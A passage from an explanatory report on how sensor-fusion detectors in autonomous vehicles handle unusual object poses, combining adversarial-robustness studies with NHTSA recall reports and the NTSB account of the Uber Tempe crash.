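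Learned fusion may make less use of radar than such a rule does. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fusion algorithms on nuScenes data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance, disturbing one sensor at a time. Blurring or distorting the images severely reduced performance, even though the radar data was still correct. Disturbing the radar data did much less harm, especially to object detection. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models depend on dense image features and filter out much of the sparse radar data.

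Fusion designs differ in which sensors they depend on. Zhu and colleagues attacked each sensor in turn and found that the model CRFNet depended mostly on its camera, while RRPN depended almost entirely on its radar. A method that merges finished detections relied about equally on camera, lidar and radar. Adding a radar therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will use it when the other sensors fail.

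A car's heading can also affect radar. Smooth metal reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light, so a flat panel returns a strong echo when it faces the sensor but deflects most of the signal away when it is angled. Cars also have curved panels, wheels and corners that return signals at other angles. Turning a car therefore probably changes its echo without eliminating it, but none of these studies measured this effect.

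### An ordinary car in front of real sensors

None of these physical experiments rotated or shifted an ordinary car in front of a camera and a lidar to find the headings or distances at which a fusion detector fails. Cao and colleagues altered the object's shape, and Zhu and colleagues put boards near the car. Huang and colleagues' results for unmodified cars come entirely from a simulator.

Zhu and colleagues' runs without the boards are the closest thing to a shifting test. An unmodified car stood on a real road while the distance to it fell from 30 metres to 5, which includes the 10 to 15 metres where Huang and colleagues' detectors had trouble. The lidar detector found the car in 97 per cent of frames and the camera detector in 99 per cent. These results are mildly reassuring about distance, at least for detectors trained on real data.

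But it leaves out most of what the simulated search measured. The saloon kept the same heading throughout. The figures cover detections but not how accurately the boxes were placed, which is where FocalsConv failed. The fusion was a simple rule rather than a learned network. An average can also hide poor detection at a particular distance. The lidar detector's misses, about 10 frames out of 343, could all have come from the same metre of road, since the paper doesn't say where they occurred.

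Experience with printed objects only partly helps predict what a real test of a turned car would find. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on lidar detectors carry over from simulation to the real world, and concludes that simulation can stand in for physical tests of feasibility. The main doubt about an adversarial object is whether its fragile, optimised shape survives printing and measurement. A turned car has no optimised shape, so the doubt is whether the weakness is general to the detector or limited to a version trained on small simulated images.

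A physical test would be fairly simple, because nothing has to move while the sensors record. Testing one parked car at headings from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 5, and at six distances from 10 to 15 metres, would take 78 placements. This grid could miss a failure that spans only a degree or two of heading, but it should catch one that spans more than 5 degrees. Those wider failures are the most likely to last for several frames in traffic. The researchers would also have to measure the car's true position to within a few centimetres, and its heading to within about a degree, for each placement, so that they could tell whether the system had missed the car or detected it in the wrong place.

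## Public roads: crashes and recalls

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup's front wheels, which trailed at the back, were turned to one side, so it followed at an angle. The tow truck drove straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, with part of the pickup in the lane to its right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both Waymos were empty, and the collisions caused no injuries and only minor damage.

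The details come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Manufacturers file these reports to notify the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of a defect. Waymo wrote that its software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. Its public statement, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. In the recall report, Waymo marked the cause of the defect as not reported.

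### Detecting an object and predicting its motion

A fusion detector finds and classifies objects. Later software tracks them and uses the boxes and the objects' recent movements to predict their paths.

A simple predictor might assume that a vehicle moves along its own length. If the vehicle actually travels at speed v in a direction that differs from its heading by an angle θ, the prediction drifts sideways by

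v sin θ

every second. For a pickup moving at 10 metres per second and angled by 20 degrees, that is 3.4 metres per second, so after one second the prediction is wrong by about the width of a lane. Waymo has not disclosed how its predictor works, and a real one would also use the pickup's past positions. But the example shows how a vehicle could crash even though its detector had measured the pickup's position and heading perfectly.

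The Phoenix collisions resemble the failures in Huang and colleagues' simulations. The object was an ordinary vehicle, its heading was unusual for its place on the road, and Waymo reported no sensor fault. Software that works well at common headings failed at a rare one. The error also seems repeatable, since two cars with the same software hit the same pickup within minutes.

However, they don't show that a fusion detector missed a rotated vehicle. That would require evidence that the box was absent, had too low a score or was in the wrong place. Waymo's account suggests that its cars had detected the pickup, because software can't predict the motion of an object it hasn't found. The detector may still have contributed, for example by confusing the pickup's front with its back. A box turned by 180 degrees covers the same space, so its IoU would still be 1, and the tests in the simulation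 would not have caught the error.

### When tracking makes things worse

Tracking can help a vehicle follow a turning car through a few missed frames, but it seems to have contributed to a crash in San Francisco. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour, according to a Cruise statement reported by The Robot Report.

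Cruise calls this a prediction error. The rear of the bus was visible and slowing down, but the software gave more weight to its estimate of the front section, which was no longer visible. The bus's shape and the hidden front section caused the difficulty, so the crash provides little evidence about unusual headings.

In a 2018 crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the software had the opposite problem and kept discarding information it already had. A test vehicle that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. Huang and colleagues cite the crash as motivation for COMMIT. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated it and published a timeline of the software's decisions.

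| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | radar | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | lidar | unknown | stationary |
| 4.2 | lidar | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | lidar | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | lidar | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | lidar | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | lidar | bicycle | along the next lane |
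| 1.5 | lidar | unknown | stationary, partly in the Uber's path |
| 1.2 | lidar | bicycle | in the Uber's path |

The software detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. Under the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, a car travelling at 44 miles (71 kilometres) an hour needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. The software first detected her more than three seconds before braking had to begin.

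The failure began when the software kept changing its classification of the woman. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, and treated her as stationary or as moving along the lane like other traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down.

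Fusion also contributed to the crash. The radar estimated the woman's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. As in Zhong and colleagues' simulations of Openpilot, the software discarded useful information when combining sensor data. The timeline doesn't attribute any of the labels to the cameras, so it doesn't show how the software combined camera and lidar data.

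Uber disclosed more about its fix than the other companies. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, which replayed the sensor data from the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

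The same NTSB document mentions another crash that seems closer to a semantic transformation, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck out into its lane. The bollard was an ordinary object in an unusual pose, but the document does not identify which stage of the software failed. The crash was one of two, among 37 earlier crashes and incidents, in which the Uber vehicle was the one that hit something.

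### Possible detection failures

A recall by Zoox, another robotaxi company, comes closer to a missed detection. On 8 May 2025, an electric-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a vehicle stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying at certain places right next to it, then drive off.

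The person's pose clearly matters, since the defect concerns people who are lying down, but so does their position. Someone on the ground beside a car may be partly or completely outside the view of its sensors. Zoox fixed the problem with software alone. The sensors may have recorded the rider and the detector missed them, or the update may have made the vehicle keep track of people it had already detected, but Zoox does not say which.

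Waymo's largest set of relevant collisions involved chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA asked the company about seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the company's software detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two.

Thinness is a more likely cause than pose, at least for chains. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, and a chain can hang between them. To a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a chain 1 centimetre thick would appear only about a third of a pixel thick at that distance. Waymo's sensors may have finer resolution, but a chain's thinness still reduces the data from both lidar and camera. Gates could match the rotation experiment more closely, because a half-open gate is a panel turned about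 a vertical axis, but Waymo does not report the angles of the gates its cars hit.

NHTSA also investigated collisions with parked vehicles and noted that some of the objects were clearly visible and that a competent driver would be expected to avoid them. Its investigation covered 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The Star reported in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing its analysis of the data and two Waymo recalls. One was the recall for gates and chains, and the other followed a collision with a utility pole.

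### Other recent recalls

On 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car after wrongly predicting its movement. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect involving cars that edge out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stop. At more than 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour, a Zoox vehicle could predict too confidently that such a car would continue into its lane. The software had evidently detected the other car, whose heading is unusual for traffic in the lane but normal for a car leaving a driveway.

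Other recalls have even less to do with pose. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers vehicles that stopped for school buses but could then drive on because the software determined that they were blocking the buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns vehicles that detected a flooded lane and slowed down without stopping. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a vehicle that drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke in June 2026. Smoke can affect cameras and lidar together and may have done so here, but the cause would not be an object's heading or distance.

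### What the software updates changed

The table covers the five recalls most relevant to unusual poses or missed objects. The last column gives the time from the collision or fall to the first updated software.

| Incident | Stage that failed | Vehicles recalled | Time to first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup | prediction | 444 | 9 days |
| Cruise, articulated bus | prediction of a hidden section | 300 | 2 days |
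| Zoox, car in a driveway | prediction | 270 | 8 days |
| Zoox, fallen rider | detection or tracking | 270 | 13 days |
| Waymo, gates and chains | detection or response | 1,212 | updates already under way |

None of these companies disclosed what the new software did differently. They may have retrained a network, added a rule for one situation or made the vehicle more cautious overall. A rule for badly towed vehicles, for example, would prevent another crash like the one in Phoenix but would not help the software handle vehicles at other unusual headings.

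Outsiders also can't check most claims that a fix worked, and Waymo's school-bus update shows why this is a problem. According to The Machine Record, an online registry of such cases, NHTSA is examining whether the update worked, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed it. The registry is a secondary source with at least one wrong date, so these claims should be checked against NHTSA's own records.

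### Deliberate attacks

None of these reports describes a deliberate semantic attack on a deployed vehicle, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. The reports cover Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Uber vehicles in the United States, and their purpose is to document defects and crashes. Police records, companies' security disclosures and reports from other countries could describe attacks that these reports do not.

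A semantic attack would also be hard to recognise. A car deliberately parked at an awkward angle looks like any badly parked car, whereas a patch or a laser leaves physical evidence or suspicious data. Investigators would need evidence of intent, such as a message or repeated attempts at the same place. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the tow-truck driver meant to confuse its cars, but one ordinary object still caused two collisions, much as an attacker would want.

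### What incident reports cannot show

Researchers can't calculate how often a detector fails at a given heading from incident reports alone, because the reports leave out the vehicles it handled correctly. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles (16 million kilometres) without a driver by February 2024, but it did not publish how many vehicles at unusual headings its cars had passed safely. The Phoenix collisions could have been two failures in two encounters or two in 2,000. Both collisions involved the same pickup, so they provide little more information about unusual headings than one would.

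A lack of reported crashes wouldn't rule out fusion failures either. Even if a fleet passed 300 vehicles at a particular angle in independent encounters without an error, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate at that angle was below about 1 per cent.

The reports also leave out most errors that did not lead to a crash. If a detector puts a car 2 metres from its true position for half a second and then corrects itself, the vehicle may do nothing unusual and no one outside the company will know. Huang and colleagues' simulations count this kind of error as a failure, so a detector could do badly in their tests and still have few reported incidents.

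Access to sensor data is the remaining obstacle. The NTSB got a playback of the Tempe crash by asking Uber for it, and the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit was in the group that examined the vehicle's automation, but the published timeline doesn't include the bounding boxes' dimensions, headings or confidence scores. Waymo hasn't published a record of those values for the last few seconds before impact with the Phoenix pickup. Together with the pickup's true position, such a record would show whether the detector had placed it correctly.
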